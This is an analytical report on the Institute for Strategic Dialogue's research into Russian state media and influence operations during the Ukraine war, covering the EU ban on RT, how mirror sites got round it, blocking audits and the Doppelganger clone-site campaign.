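# The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's research on Russian information operations and the Ukraine war

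## What ISD is, what the EU banned in 2022, and how ISD's findings reach governments and platforms

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) is a London-based research organisation that studies extremism, hate and information operations (coordinated, deceptive attempts to sway public opinion). Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it has investigated how Russian state media and Russia-aligned operations reach audiences abroad. Some banned outlets return under new web addresses. Other operators clone news sites and impersonate journalists, or publish so many articles that the material appears on other websites and in chatbot answers.

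ISD grew in 2006 out of the Club of Three, a networking forum that George Weidenfeld had founded ten years earlier, according to Surf Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia's article. Its early work dealt with extremism rather than Russia. ISD's *Governance* dates the UK charity to 2008, the American branch to 2009 and the German one to 2019. There are also branches in France, Jordan and Canada. ISD's technical partner is CASM Technology, which builds software for sorting and analysing large sets of social media posts.

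The invasion changed the mix of ISD's work. In ISD's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2022* (2022), the trustees say the team mobilised at once to focus on how and where pro-Kremlin propaganda reaches foreign audiences. Analysts began with places they already knew how to search, such as the German-language Facebook groups in *German-language disinformation about the Russian invasion of Ukraine on Facebook*. They soon moved on to TikTok, the hashtag #IStandWithRussia and the ways Russian state media were getting round a new EU ban.

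### The ban and the case against it

On 1 March 2022 the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted Regulation 2022/350. It took effect the next day and added Article 2f to the EU's existing sanctions on Russia. The article bans operators from broadcasting any content from the outlets named in an annex, including RT, or helping anyone else to broadcast it. The ban covers cable, satellite, internet television, internet service providers, video-sharing platforms and apps. The article also suspends the outlets' broadcasting licences and distribution contracts. Since June 2022 companies have also been banned from advertising in the outlets' content. A general clause of the sanctions forbids anyone from knowingly taking part in circumvention. Reading RT is not an offence, because the ban applies to those who carry its content.

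The EU first banned Sputnik and the English, British, German, French and Spanish services of RT, the Kremlin's international broadcaster. It later added Russia's big domestic television channels, then the Arabic services of RT and Sputnik, then the news agency RIA Novosti and the newspaper Izvestia, and in February 2025 several websites, including Lenta and NewsFront. By 1 June 2025 the ban covered 26 media entities, according to ISD's *Holding the line* (2025).

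Member states are responsible for enforcing the ban, which includes setting the penalties and is supposed to include making internet providers block the sites. The law's annex names only the outlets, and ISD complained that neither the sanctions packages nor the European Commission's online tracker gives their domains. Each provider therefore has to work out for itself which sites to block, and blocking has been patchy.

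The free-expression objection is reasonable. Ministers, rather than a court or an independent media regulator, shut down whole outlets, including their lawful programmes, and took away the public's chance to hear the other side's account of a war. RT France raised much of this objection in March 2022, when it asked the EU's General Court to annul the ban. It also argued that the Council had no power to adopt the ban and had not given it a hearing.

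The court, sitting as a Grand Chamber, dismissed the action on 27 July 2022 (*RT France v Council*, case T-125/22). It accepted that the ban limited freedom of expression, but found that the limit had a basis in law, respected the core of the right, pursued a legitimate aim and was proportionate. The judges held that the ban respected the core of the right because it was temporary and reversible, and because RT France could still do research and interviews in the EU and make programmes for audiences elsewhere. The ban's aim was to protect the EU's public order and security and to put pressure on Russia to end the war. The judges found it proportionate because the Council had enough evidence that the Russian state controlled the channel and that its coverage presented the invasion as justified, and because milder measures, such as warning banners or a ban on particular items, would not have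 worked as well against a rolling news channel.

Much of that reasoning relies on the ban being "temporary". But the Council tied its end to the end of both the aggression and the propaganda, so it could continue indefinitely. When ISD audited the ban in mid-2025, it had lasted more than three years and covered far more outlets than the judges had considered.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Content from a sanctioned outlet counts as illegal content. A link that displays none of the outlet's content does not technically count, as ISD acknowledges, though such links can still send plenty of traffic to the outlet's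 website.

### Two early studies: Bucha and Wikipedia

Russian troops left Bucha, a town outside Kyiv, at the end of March 2022, and the world saw pictures of dead civilians in the streets. Russian officials and embassies said Ukraine had staged the scene. Within three weeks, ISD published a study titled *On Facebook, Content Denying Russian Atrocities in Bucha is More Popular* (2022).

Analysts took the ten most shared Facebook posts about Bucha in each of 20 countries, 14 of them in the EU. ISD chose the countries by the languages its staff could read. Of the 200 posts, which dated from 30 March to 6 April, 55 (27.5%) disputed the events, according to Arab News' *Facebook content disputing violence in Bucha shared more than the truth*. The share varied a great deal by country: seven of the top ten posts in Slovakia carried pro-Kremlin narratives, as did half of those in Austria and the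 Czech Republic, according to *Posts with disinformation about Russia's crimes in Bucha are more popular* by IMI, a Ukrainian media organisation.

So most of the popular posts did not deny the killings. The headline claim of ISD's *Facebook posts disputing Bucha massacre outperform verified sources and information* (2022) is based on shares. People shared the disputing posts 208,000 times and the others 172,000 times. If both totals come from the same 200 posts, the disputing posts averaged about 3,800 shares each and the others about 1,200.

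ISD's finding doesn't generalise far, although the paper's title, read alone, suggests something broader. ISD sampled only the most shared posts and took as many from Cyprus as from Germany. The Ukrainian civic group OPORA instead collected roughly 10,000 Facebook posts that mentioned Bucha between 2 and 4 April. It found that 509 of them, about 5%, pushed the Russian version, and 446 of those were in Russian, Bulgarian or another Slavic language. The two results are compatible, because denial was a small part of what people posted but a much larger part of the most shared posts, at least in some countries.

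The second study, done with CASM, was *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (Miller, Smith and colleagues, 2022). It examined whether anyone was manipulating the English-language article on the Russo-Ukrainian war. By 1 March 2022, 1,766 users had edited that article 7,905 times. Wikipedia's volunteers had since blocked 89 of these users for various reasons. The researchers excluded three malfunctioning bots and studied the remaining 86, of whom 41 had been blocked for suspected sock puppetry (one person posing as several) or similar abuse.

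These 86 editors had made 681 edits to the article. Analysts checked every web domain the edits linked to against two lists of state-affiliated and biased outlets, and researched the unlisted domains themselves. They found 22 edits that linked to domains they classed as state-sponsored or affiliated, and after reading them judged 16 contentious. Some of these inserted Kremlin press releases or quotations, while others toned down the language around pro-Western accounts or changed the historical background in Russia's favour.

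The team found only 16 edits, and its filter was broad. The 37 domains include RT and kremlin.ru, but also Ukrainian outlets such as ukrinform.ua and the American conservative site The Blaze. When the team searched for the same kinds of link in all the edits by the 86 editors, it found 2,421 edits on 667 pages. The page at the top was a list of traffic collisions, and the 2021 Formula One season also appeared. People cite Russian news sites for Russian car crashes, and a filter based on links cannot separate those citations from propaganda.

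Miller and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the work indicative, and say that they described accounts already known to be suspicious rather than detecting new ones and had no ordinary editors for comparison. ISD's *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024) added that comparison. It grouped more than 13,000 revisions by 1,988 editors, both legitimate and illegitimate, according to the meaning of the text. Most of the 176 resulting clusters gathered edits to one page or topic, regardless of whether the editors were legitimate.

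Experienced Wikipedia editors who worked on the war articles said in interviews for *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024) that they had seen no conclusive evidence of a state-backed operation there. The main articles had some of the site's strictest protections. Bias lasted longer in peripheral articles that fewer people watch, according to a summary by the University of Michigan School of Information. This work shows that bad-faith editors pushed Kremlin-friendly material into the article, but it does not show that the Kremlin sent them.

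### The evidence and its limits

ISD uses the same few kinds of evidence in nearly all its work on Russia. Domain registration records show when someone registered a web address, which company sold it and often which servers it uses. They seldom include the owner's name, because registrars now hide most owners' details. Two sites on the same server may have the same owner, or their owners may just use the same hosting firm.

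Traffic figures come from commercial services, chiefly SimilarWeb and Semrush, which have no access to a website's own logs unless the owner shares them. They estimate traffic from the browsing of a sample of internet users, so their figures are a fair guide to the size of a site with millions of visitors, but a figure of 800 a month could be badly off. A virtual private network (VPN), which many people use to get round a block, can make a visitor in Berlin appear to be in another country. In the 2025 audit, ISD could not tell whether visits from EU countries occurred because providers had failed to block the sites or because users had evaded the block. Time on a page can also mislead. People who watch the live stream of the channel Rossiya 1 stay long and click little, which reflects how people watch television more than their devotion to the channel.

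Social media search tools find only posts that the platform makes available and that the analyst thinks to look for. Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool OPORA used for its Bucha count, in August 2024. For ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025), on the fake-video operation Matryoshka, analysts searched X for themes and countries that Russian operations usually target. They acknowledge that X removed some posts before they could record them and that their search missed others.

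Another method is hand coding, in which analysts read each item and put it in a category. They catch irony and context that software misses, but the result depends on the analyst. Miller and colleagues give no figure for how often two analysts agreed on what was "contentious".

None of this measures persuasion. A visit to RT's German site may come from someone who believes its claims, a journalist, a student or an ISD analyst. Some likes may not come from people; on the Matryoshka posts whose interactions ISD reviewed, all of the engagement arrived within a single minute. Organic engagement, which comes from real users, is better evidence of reach, but people also share things to mock them. To show that propaganda changed minds, a researcher would need to know what people believed before and after they saw it, and compare them with similar people who did not see it. ISD's studies of the war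 are not designed to do this, but they can establish that material was available and roughly how many people it may have reached.

### Who pays

Governments are the largest source of ISD's money. The UK charity had an income of £6.13 million in 2024, according to ISD's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). The report's entries for governments and multilateral institutions add up to about £2.96 million, or 48% of that income. The American branch gave £1.13 million, foundations about £0.86 million and companies about £0.24 million. The public funders include the US State Department, the EU, the British Foreign Office and Home Office, and the governments of Germany, Canada, Denmark, Australia and New Zealand. ISD's *Partnerships & Funders* lists Facebook, Google and Microsoft among the funders since 2018.

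The UK charity's income fell during the war, from £6.83 million in 2021 to £6.01 million in 2022 and £5.72 million in 2023, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*.

Still, nearly all of these governments back Ukraine, and some have paid for work on this subject. The US State Department's Global Engagement Center sponsored the competition that led to the Wikipedia study. In Germany, ISD lobbies on the DSA while receiving EU money to monitor whether platforms comply with it. Its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), puts 2025 EU funding for that project and one other at €860,001 to €870,000. The lobbying aims listed in the entry include firm enforcement of the DSA, a larger research budget and EU money for groups like ISD.

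Most of the documented criticism of ISD comes from elsewhere. InfluenceWatch, a website critical of ISD, lists it under "censorship advocacy" and reports the accusation that it suppresses conservative views by labelling mainstream opinions as misinformation. ISD's general answer to doubts about its independence is its funding policy, where it says that its contracts with donors ensure that funding "in no way influences the findings", and that it may refuse or return money that conflicts with its principles.

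A policy doesn't prove that an organisation follows it. A better safeguard is that outsiders can repeat some of the work. For example, anyone can test whether a German internet provider blocks rt.com, whoever paid for the first test. Judgements about which narratives count as pro-Kremlin are harder to check, so who funds them matters more.

### How findings travel, and what counts as use

ISD's findings reach officials by several paths, some of them private. ISD says it gave briefings at the Foreign Office and the White House in 2022, and reports funding for a task force that contributed to the EU's Disinformation Situation Centre, which exposes false claims about the war. In 2024, as part of a consortium, ISD sent monthly reports to the Commission department responsible for the DSA. The department also received an internal report on Doppelganger, the operation that clones news sites, and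 its use of Meta's advertising system. ISD also runs the Digital Policy Lab, a standing forum where governments and regulators discuss platform rules. Sixty-five officials and experts attended the forum's Berlin summit in October 2024.

ISD also belongs to the FIMI-ISAC, a network of groups that share data on what the EU calls foreign information manipulation and interference, and it investigated Matryoshka as a member. There is less on record about ISD giving evidence to parliaments. Its head of election integrity testified to a US House committee in 2022, but about election disinformation, not the war. ISD's relationship with platforms is awkward because it advises technology companies and has taken money from several of them, but also regularly publishes research on their failures.

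ISD's findings reach governments and platforms most visibly through the press. The Guardian covered the Bucha study, and ISD researchers identified ten pro-Putin Facebook groups for the BBC's *Putin's mysterious Facebook 'superfans' on a mission*. Such coverage can get a platform to act faster than a report can, but it also makes it hard to say afterwards who prompted the action.

Given that difficulty, this report treats use of ISD's work as documented only when a government or platform has cited ISD in a statement or said that it acted on ISD's findings. A case that a regulator opens a month after an ISD report, without naming a source, does not count. Several groups usually investigate the same operation at once, so the regulator may have read ISD, a French government agency or a newspaper, or may already have been working on the case for a year. Briefings and internal reports are not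 enough on their own either. The Doppelganger report was delivered to the Commission, for example, but that does not show that the Commission used it. This test will miss some real influence, since officials often act on a briefing without naming who gave it.

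## How banned Russian state media stayed reachable in the EU, and how regulators responded

When someone types rt.com into a browser, the browser first needs the site's IP address, the number used to reach it on the internet. It sends the name to a server called a resolver, which looks it up in the domain name system (DNS) and returns the address. The browser then connects to the web server at that address, which sends back the page. Most people use their internet provider's resolver without ever noticing it.

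A provider usually blocks a site by adding its domain name to a blocklist. The provider's DNS resolver then reports that the domain does not exist, or sends the browser to a page about the block. ISD compares this to removing a number from the phone book, because the site is still online but the browser cannot find it. The method is simple and affects only the named site, whereas blocking an IP address can also cut off unrelated sites that share it.

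A blocklist covers only the domains on it, so RT can copy its site to a new domain and stay reachable there until the provider blocks that one too. The block also exists only in the provider's resolver. A phone, router or browser that uses another resolver, such as Google's or Cloudflare's, still gets the site's real address. Some people switch resolvers to get round a block, and some devices use a different one by default.

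In its August 2025 audit of the ban, ISD sent five test queries for lenta.ru, a banned Russian news site, through one large German internet provider, without requiring the provider's own resolver to answer. Three queries went to that resolver, which returned a message that the domain did not exist. The other two went to a resolver owned by a Russian internet and media company, which returned the site's address. Five queries about one site show that some queries get past the block, but not how many Germans reach banned sites this way.

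Outside researchers found much the same across Europe. Kristoff, Resing and colleagues report in *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) that DNS blocking was the most common method, that public resolvers rarely enforced the ban, and that nobody successfully policed mirror sites. Of the networks they saw blocking rt.com, 77% had started within three months.

### Four ways round the ban

ISD found the workarounds by accident. In the summer of 2022, its analysts wanted to see how RT wrote about Ukrainian refugees. They couldn't open RT's own pages, but some of the articles still appeared in their Google results, analyst Kata Balint told Carbonaro for the Euronews article *Ukraine war misinformation from Russia Today is slipping through the cracks*.

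Balint, Arcostanzo and colleagues (2022), in *RT Articles are Finding their Way to European Audiences*, then took 66 RT articles that cast the refugees in a bad light, searched Google for the exact titles and sorted the results by hand. They found four kinds of site:

- 14 alternative domains and subdomains, identical to RT and running on RT's own infrastructure
- 5 mirror sites, also identical, on servers that the analysts could not tie to RT
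- 112 copy-paste sites, which reprint whole RT articles
- 46 aggregators (52 in the study's chart), which show a title or a few paragraphs and link to RT

Only the alternative domains are clearly RT's work. Seven German ones appeared on 6 April 2022 and three Spanish ones two days later. Balint thought the copy-paste sites were probably run for profit, since they take articles from many kinds of sources.

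RT also directed its followers to alternative addresses. Until 1 April, its Spanish-language Twitter account, ActualidadRT, linked almost entirely to RT's official addresses. It then switched to actualidad-rt.com, moved gradually to esrt.press from mid-May and added another address at the end of June. Twitter users shared links to the alternative and mirror domains more than 450,000 times between February and June. But apart from RT's own accounts, the heaviest sharers seem to live in Latin America, where the EU ban doesn't apply, so that total is a poor measure of sharing in Europe.

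### How much of the audience left

In October 2022 ISD published a larger study, *Effectiveness of the sanctions on Russian state-affiliated media in the European Union*, by Balint, Wildon and colleagues. It covered 69 news sites belonging to RT or to Rossiya Segodnya, the state media group that runs Sputnik. The researchers attributed a site to either organisation only if they found at least two technical links, such as a shared IP address and a shared Google Analytics account.

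SimilarWeb estimates that visits from the EU averaged 54 million a month from July to September 2021 and fell 74%, to 14 million, in June 2022. Worldwide visits fell 18%. If June was a typical month, visits from outside the EU fell only about 7%, so the ban probably caused most of the European drop, rather than a general loss of interest in RT.

The figures for individual countries are much less reliable. SimilarWeb gave only the five largest national audiences for each site. The study reports a 100% fall, to no visits at all, in Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Czechia, Ireland and Sweden, but more probably these countries dropped out of every site's top five. The reported rises of 953% in Estonia and 461% in the Netherlands may partly reflect those countries entering the top five of more sites. The EU total relies on the same lists, so 74% may be somewhat too high, though an audience as large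 as Germany's is unlikely to have been missed this way.

Worldwide, visits to the sites from search engines fell by 100% and visits from social media by 70%, while direct visits, by people who typed or pasted the address, fell by 40%. The search figure is hard to take literally, but it makes sense that search visits fell most and direct visits least. Google and others had removed RT and Sputnik from their results, so readers who never typed in RT's address lost their usual route to the site.

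RT won some of this audience back. The 69 sites included 19 alternative RT domains, 12 of them created after the ban was announced. They drew 3.8 million visits in June 2022, including 3.3 million from the EU, which was nearly a quarter of all EU visits in the study.

Copies on other people's websites are harder to count. To count them, ISD worked with the University of Amsterdam and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of the German Marshall Fund, on the Information Laundromat, a tool that searches for an article's text in four search engines, a news database and a plagiarism checker, and scores how closely each result matches. In *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll*, Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues (2024) ran 1,547 English-language RT articles from 2023 through the tool. Filtering out weak matches left 386 domains, which they round to 400. In searches set to Belgium, RT itself did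 not appear, but 316 domains carried its articles or near copies of them.

The 386 domains vary widely. One is a men's interest site with posts on grilling and off-road cars, whose world news comes almost entirely from RT. Four are abandoned domains that someone revived, with a Chinese home page for what looks like an online lottery and copies of RT articles on other pages. The list also includes Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, which count if even one user posted a copy there. Schafer and colleagues say that they cannot show intent and that some sites credit RT openly. They think 386 is more likely an undercount, partly because the tool seldom catches translations. That is a serious gap for the EU, where most people read the news in languages other than English.

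Maristany de las Casas and Reyes (2025) tested 31 mirror domains and subdomains of RT Deutsch, RT's German service, on Germany's four largest internet providers. They published the results in *The achilles’ heel of EU’s media sanctions* two days before the federal election of February 2025. (ISD now also used "mirror" for copies on RT's own infrastructure.) Thirteen of the mirrors opened on all three of the largest providers. All 13 dated from July 2023 or later, so the providers had probably not added them to their blocklists. One provider blocked the domain rtde.world but not two of its subdomains. The fourth-largest provider, with about 17% of users, blocked nothing, not even RT Deutsch's original site.

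Together the mirrors attracted about a third as many visitors as the original site, which had 3.5 million in December 2021. Even that figure may be too high, because adding up visitors across sites counts a person who uses three mirrors three times. The study emphasizes the mirrors' "strong user engagement", meaning that visitors stay and click at least as much as before the ban. But people who seek out a mirror are likely to be RT's keenest readers, so average engagement would rise even if nobody had become more loyal.

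### The 2025 audit

ISD's August 2025 audit covered all 26 banned outlets. Analysts matched them to 58 domains and tested each domain once on the three largest internet providers in each of six countries, for a total of 1,044 tests across 18 providers. The providers blocked the domain in 247 tests, or 23.7%.

| Country | How many of the 58 domains each provider blocked |
|---|---|
| Germany | 25 to 33 |
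| France | 14 to 28 |
| Italy | more than two-thirds at one provider, none at the other two |
| Czech Republic | 17 at the strictest provider |
| Poland | 9 at most |
| Slovakia | none |

In March 2022, Slovakia's National Security Authority used the country's cybersecurity law to block four pro-Russian websites, but the law allowed such blocks for only three months. Parliament extended the power to 30 September 2022 and then let it expire. ISD says that, as a result, both those sites and the banned Russian outlets are accessible in Slovakia. Slovakia lost a national procedure for ordering blocks, but the EU ban remained in force there because EU regulations bind Slovak companies directly.

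One domain, voiceofeurope.com, failed on all 18 providers, and ISD thinks the site is probably dead. Leaving it out hardly changes the overall blocking rate. If ISD counted those failures as blocks, the rate without the domain is 229 in 1,026 tests, or 22.3%. If it did not, the rate is 247 in 1,026, or 24.1%. ISD reported zero blocks for Slovakia, which suggests that it did not count them.

A bigger weakness is that the 23.7% figure counts every test equally. Thirteen of the 58 sites had fewer than 1,000 monthly visitors worldwide, yet failing to block one of them counts as much as failing to block RT's main site. Nine of the 18 providers blocked rt.com, but only one blocked Sputnik's sputnikglobe.com. The figure therefore measures how thoroughly providers blocked the listed sites, not what share of the banned outlets' readers they stopped.

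The audit also found that roughly 2,450 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) published about 49,100 posts linking to banned domains in May 2025. Nearly three-quarters of the links led to RT. Posts in English, Spanish, Russian and Arabic far outnumbered those in French and German, and many of their readers must live outside the EU. ISD's summary calls the posts predominantly French and German, which is true only among the languages of the six countries. X had withheld most of the banned outlets' official accounts in the EU, but accounts linked to 11 of the outlets were still open there.

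### "Effective" in 2022, "largely ineffective" in 2025

ISD's two verdicts don't conflict, because in 2022 it measured how many people visited the banned sites, and in 2025 it tested whether internet providers' DNS resolvers still gave out the sites' addresses. A site can be easy to open and still lose most of its readers once it disappears from search results and social media feeds.

In the audit's traffic data, five banned domains had more than 50,000 monthly visitors from Germany, where providers blocked the most. None had more than 30,000 from Italy, where two of the three providers blocked nothing. RT publishes in German but not in Italian, which probably explains more of the difference than blocking does.

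The peer-reviewed paper *Blocking the information war?* (Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij, 2024) tested the audience claim by following 492 public Facebook groups in nine Western European countries for three months before and after the ban. These groups regularly shared far-right, anti-vaccine or conspiracy content, so their members were among those most likely to look for RT. Links to RT and Sputnik collapsed, even counting the mirrors on the researchers' list, and other pro-Russian outlets did not take their place. But among the 50 Telegram channels the groups shared most, the number of pro-Russian ones rose from 7 to 14.

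This supports ISD's 2022 conclusion, at least for Facebook. The Telegram result is harder to interpret because the invasion began six days before the ban and could have made pro-Russian channels popular even without it. The study has no comparison group outside the EU to separate the effects of the invasion and the ban.

More recent checks support the 2025 conclusion. *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network*, from the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, DFRLab, found in April 2026 that several European providers blocked rt.com, but that swentr.site, a copy RT registered within days of the ban, still opened throughout the EU. According to InternetUA's *Telegram та дзеркальні сайти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the German newsroom Correctiv found more than 20 RT DE mirrors in February 2026 that were accessible through Germany's largest providers and appeared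 in ordinary searches. In June, a new RT account on X collected about 6 million views in five days.

Even so, the German media lawyers Beetz, Lipinski and Maurer (2026), in *Verbieten, sanktionieren, bestrafen*, credit the sanctions with making RT and other Russian state media much less relevant in the EU. That seems right for the general public, because far fewer people now run into RT by chance, though those who look for it can still find it fairly easily.

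### A domain list, faster blocking and the objections

ISD wants the Commission to maintain a public, official list of each banned outlet's domains. It also wants member states to adopt dynamic blocking orders, which let a court or regulator add new addresses as they appear. ISD's conditions for these orders are judicial oversight, public blocklists, a way to appeal, narrow targets and time limits.

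Such orders would shorten the time a new mirror stays reachable, but would not by themselves stop anyone from using an outside DNS resolver. To prevent this, providers would have to redirect their customers' DNS queries to their own resolvers or block by IP address, and both go much further than editing a list.

Wider blocking also means more mistakes. Germany already has a private body that arranges for sites to be blocked for copyright infringement. Schwarzbeck (2026) reported in June, in *Clearingstelle Urheberrecht sperrt Domain wegen Rechtschreibfehler*, that the body had blocked a nonexistent domain because of a spelling mistake, which an 18-year-old student caught. The mistake harmed nobody, but a similar one could block a lawful site, which is a good argument for ISD's condition that blocklists be public.

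The Alliance for Securing Democracy, ISD's partner on the Laundromat, examined the links that official RT and Sputnik accounts posted on X and Telegram in 2024. It found 308 that led to mirror sites, duplicate accounts or podcasts, and concluded that a complete ban is impossible. Santos Okholm and colleagues argue that nobody can call a ban successful without knowing how many users it pushes to other platforms, and that governments must weigh such censorship against liberal values.

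The copy-paste sites raise the hardest legal question because many have no visible tie to Russia. In 2026 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the ban on RT broadly in a German case. The ban covers any openly accessible website, according to Радио Свобода's *Суд ЕС*, a report by Radio Liberty's Russian service. It applies whether or not the activity is commercial, Абрамович writes for the Ukrainian service in *Суд ЄС виніс рішення щодо розповсюдження контенту російської телекомпанії RT*. Under that interpretation, a hobby site that reprints RT articles may also be breaking the law.

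### Who acted, and whether ISD was the reason

Google's reported response to the July 2022 study is the closest to a documented case of a platform acting on ISD's findings. ISD's Balint told Carbonaro that Google said it had delisted the sites ISD found, but this account comes from ISD rather than from Google.

Timing is the only evidence that Twitter responded. The July study reported that a user in the EU could open RT's accounts by changing the country in their settings. This stopped working soon after publication, which Balint took as a sign that something had been done. Twitter did not answer Euronews' request for comment. But the February 2025 study again says that X seems to rely on the location users report, so either the loophole had reopened or ISD had reused an old recommendation.

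The Commission received ISD's findings before publication in 2022, and Balint said it was "aware of the problem". When Politico asked about the issue, Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, replied that the sanctions applied in full and that companies were responsible for applying them and national authorities for enforcing them. Three years later, ISD was still asking the Commission for a list of domains.

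National authorities were slow to act. In November 2022, Correctiv's *With a few simple steps* described how RT DE openly advertised dozens of mirrors that German authorities had not managed to shut down. ISD's tests show that German providers have since blocked some mirrors, but there is no public sign that they got the domain names from ISD.

The Dutch consumer and markets regulator, ACM, has done something close to what ISD proposed. Its *Praktische lijst met websites van gesanctioneerde (media)entiteiten* (2026), first issued on 26 August 2026, names 210 domains and covers all their subdomains, which would close the gap ISD found at rtde.world. The list includes swentr.site, as well as actualidad-rt.com and esrt.press, which ISD had named four years earlier. But ACM doesn't mention ISD, and the only reason it gives for each entry is that the domain comes from a comparable list in another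 member state. Some entries, such as livehdtv.net and live-tv-channels.org, sound more like general television directories than Russian outlets, so ACM may have copied other countries' mistakes.

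## Cloned news sites and impersonated journalists: Doppelganger, Matryoshka and the platforms' response

In mid-2022, an operation that became known as Doppelganger began publishing pro-Kremlin articles under the names of Der Spiegel, Bild, The Guardian and other outlets that had no part in it. RT's mirror sites, which have different operators, use RT's own name.

### How Doppelganger worked

The operators bought web addresses that resembled those of real news outlets. Some kept the outlet's name and changed the ending (spiegel.ltd instead of spiegel.de), while others contained a misspelling (t-onlinl.today). The operators then copied the outlet's page design and inserted their own article.

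Readers could reach a fake article only through its exact link, because the fake site's home page redirected to the real outlet's site. The operators also filtered visitors by country, as Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022) describe in *Doppelganger*. People outside Germany who opened a fake German article saw "Old Sultan", a Grimm fairy tale. This kept the operation focused on its targets and hid the fakes from foreign researchers and moderators.

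Few readers would find such a page by chance, so the operators had to direct people to it. They created Facebook pages in bulk, used each for a post or an advert, and then abandoned it. Fake profiles posted links in comments on popular pages, and Twitter accounts posted them in replies to news outlets.

Some of the forgeries supported one another. In July 2022, a clone of the news agency RBC-Ukraine ran a poll asking readers whether they would rather live in Poland, Ukraine or Russia. A fake Bild video then claimed that 68% of Ukrainian respondents had chosen Russia. A local politician from the far-right party AfD shared a fake Bild article about the survey with his 990 Facebook followers, but later deleted the post. In similar polls on a Bild clone, the results were in the page's code before anyone voted, and they added up to only 95%.

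### What ISD found in 2022, and what others found

The German news site t-online, one of the cloned outlets, exposed part of the operation in late August 2022 with ISD's help. Its article led EU DisinfoLab, a research group, to start an investigation with Qurium, a Swedish foundation that does digital forensics. EU DisinfoLab published the results on 27 September and named the operation Doppelganger. Meta announced the same day that it had removed the network from Facebook and Instagram. ISD's *Pro-Kremlin network impersonates legitimate websites and floods social media with lies* (2022) followed two days later, so it largely corroborated findings that were already public.

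ISD had to search for the network without the internal data available to Meta. The table compares ISD's counts with the totals from Meta (2022) and from Nimmo and Agranovich's *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia* (2022).

| | ISD | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned news sites | 28 domains | more than 60 sites |
| Facebook pages | 123 | 703 |
| Facebook accounts | no total | 1,633 |
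| Facebook groups | 2 | 1 |
| Instagram accounts | no total | 29 |
| Adverts | 29 adverts, shown 1.8 to 2.2 million times | about $105,000 spent |
| Tweets linking to the clones | at least 4,286 | no total |

ISD's figures are not simply a part of Meta's, because the operators kept setting up new pages and domains while both were counting.

The tweets date from 18 July to 19 August, and ISD identified 100 accounts that shared the links. Fourteen accounts posted links more than 100 times each, mostly in replies to German news outlets.

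To find out where the articles came from, ISD searched Google for the headlines or distinctive sentences of 25 of them. Seven matched articles on a website called RRN, and five matched posts on two German-language blogs. Nine seemed to be original or reused old videos, two copied news agencies and added a few sentences, and one was a German version of an article in Readovka, a pro-Kremlin Russian outlet. These add up to 24, so one article is unaccounted for.

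The best evidence of Russian involvement came from a fake Bild video, which claimed that German pensioners were afraid to die because rising gas prices had made cremation too expensive. Its metadata (information stored by the editing software) listed the 35 clips in the video. Two had Russian names, and a project folder was called "chernukha", a Russian word for grim, depressing content. Someone who worked on the video therefore probably used Russian, but the names don't show who employed them. The computer's clock was set to GMT+8, which covers Irkutsk in Siberia but also China.

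RRN's early history suggested a closer link to the Russian state. The site began as Reliable Russia News, on a domain registered with a Russian registrar on 10 March 2022. Five days later, 17 Facebook accounts of Russian cultural centres abroad shared one of its articles. The centres belong to Rossotrudnichestvo, a Russian government agency, and their posts were among the first mentions of the site that ISD could find. RRN later became Reliable Recent News and moved to a domain without "Russia" in it. The new domain dates from 6 June 2022, the same day as the earliest of the 28 clones ISD identified. ISD concluded that the same people, or related ones, might run both RRN and the clones.

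ISD called the impact "limited", because most of the posts it analysed received little or no authentic interaction. EU DisinfoLab called the operation a failure. Meta's David Agranovich also saw limited reach on Facebook and Instagram, but said it was harder to measure on Twitter, Telegram and YouTube, according to The Record's *Meta takes down hundreds of fake accounts linked to China and Russia*.

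Advertising did buy some exposure. The French adverts in ISD's sample alone appeared on screens between 1.46 and 1.73 million times. But one person may account for several of those appearances, and most people scroll past adverts.

Later click data support ISD's verdict. Bavarian intelligence examined two of the operation's servers and counted 828,842 clicks across 7,983 campaigns from May 2023 to July 2024, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022), an archive the group kept updating. That is about 104 clicks per campaign. The two servers carried only part of the operation, but their count is small next to the 3.3 million visits that RT's alternative domains drew from the EU in June 2022 alone.

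### Naming the operators

In September 2022, ISD could not identify the operators from open sources, but said that a Russian organisation or company acting in the Kremlin's interests may have run the campaign. EU DisinfoLab could not entirely rule out a false flag, in which someone else had planted the Russian clues.

On 15 December 2022, Meta attributed the operation to two Russian companies, the IT firm Structura National Technologies and the marketing and political consultancy Social Design Agency. VIGINUM, the French agency that counters foreign digital interference, confirmed the attribution in June 2023. ISD added a possible third company, Argon Labs, a year later.

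In July 2023, the Council of the EU sanctioned seven people and five entities over the RRN campaign and said that Russian government bodies or state-affiliated bodies had taken part. The list included both companies, according to Ukrinform's *'Information manipulation': EU sanctions Russian companies*. The measures freeze their assets and forbid anyone in the EU from giving them money. The US Treasury sanctioned the same companies in March 2024, and Britain followed that October.

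In September 2024, US prosecutors announced the seizure of 32 domains for trademark and money-laundering offences, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation*. According to an FBI affidavit supporting the seizure, the companies operated under the Russian government's direction and control.

An anonymous source sent about 3,000 internal files from Social Design Agency to the Süddeutsche Zeitung and the Estonian outlet Delfi. Thomas Rid, who studies the history of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, examined the files and described them in an interview, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). He said the company had a little over 100 staff and met directly with its client, Russia's Presidential Administration.

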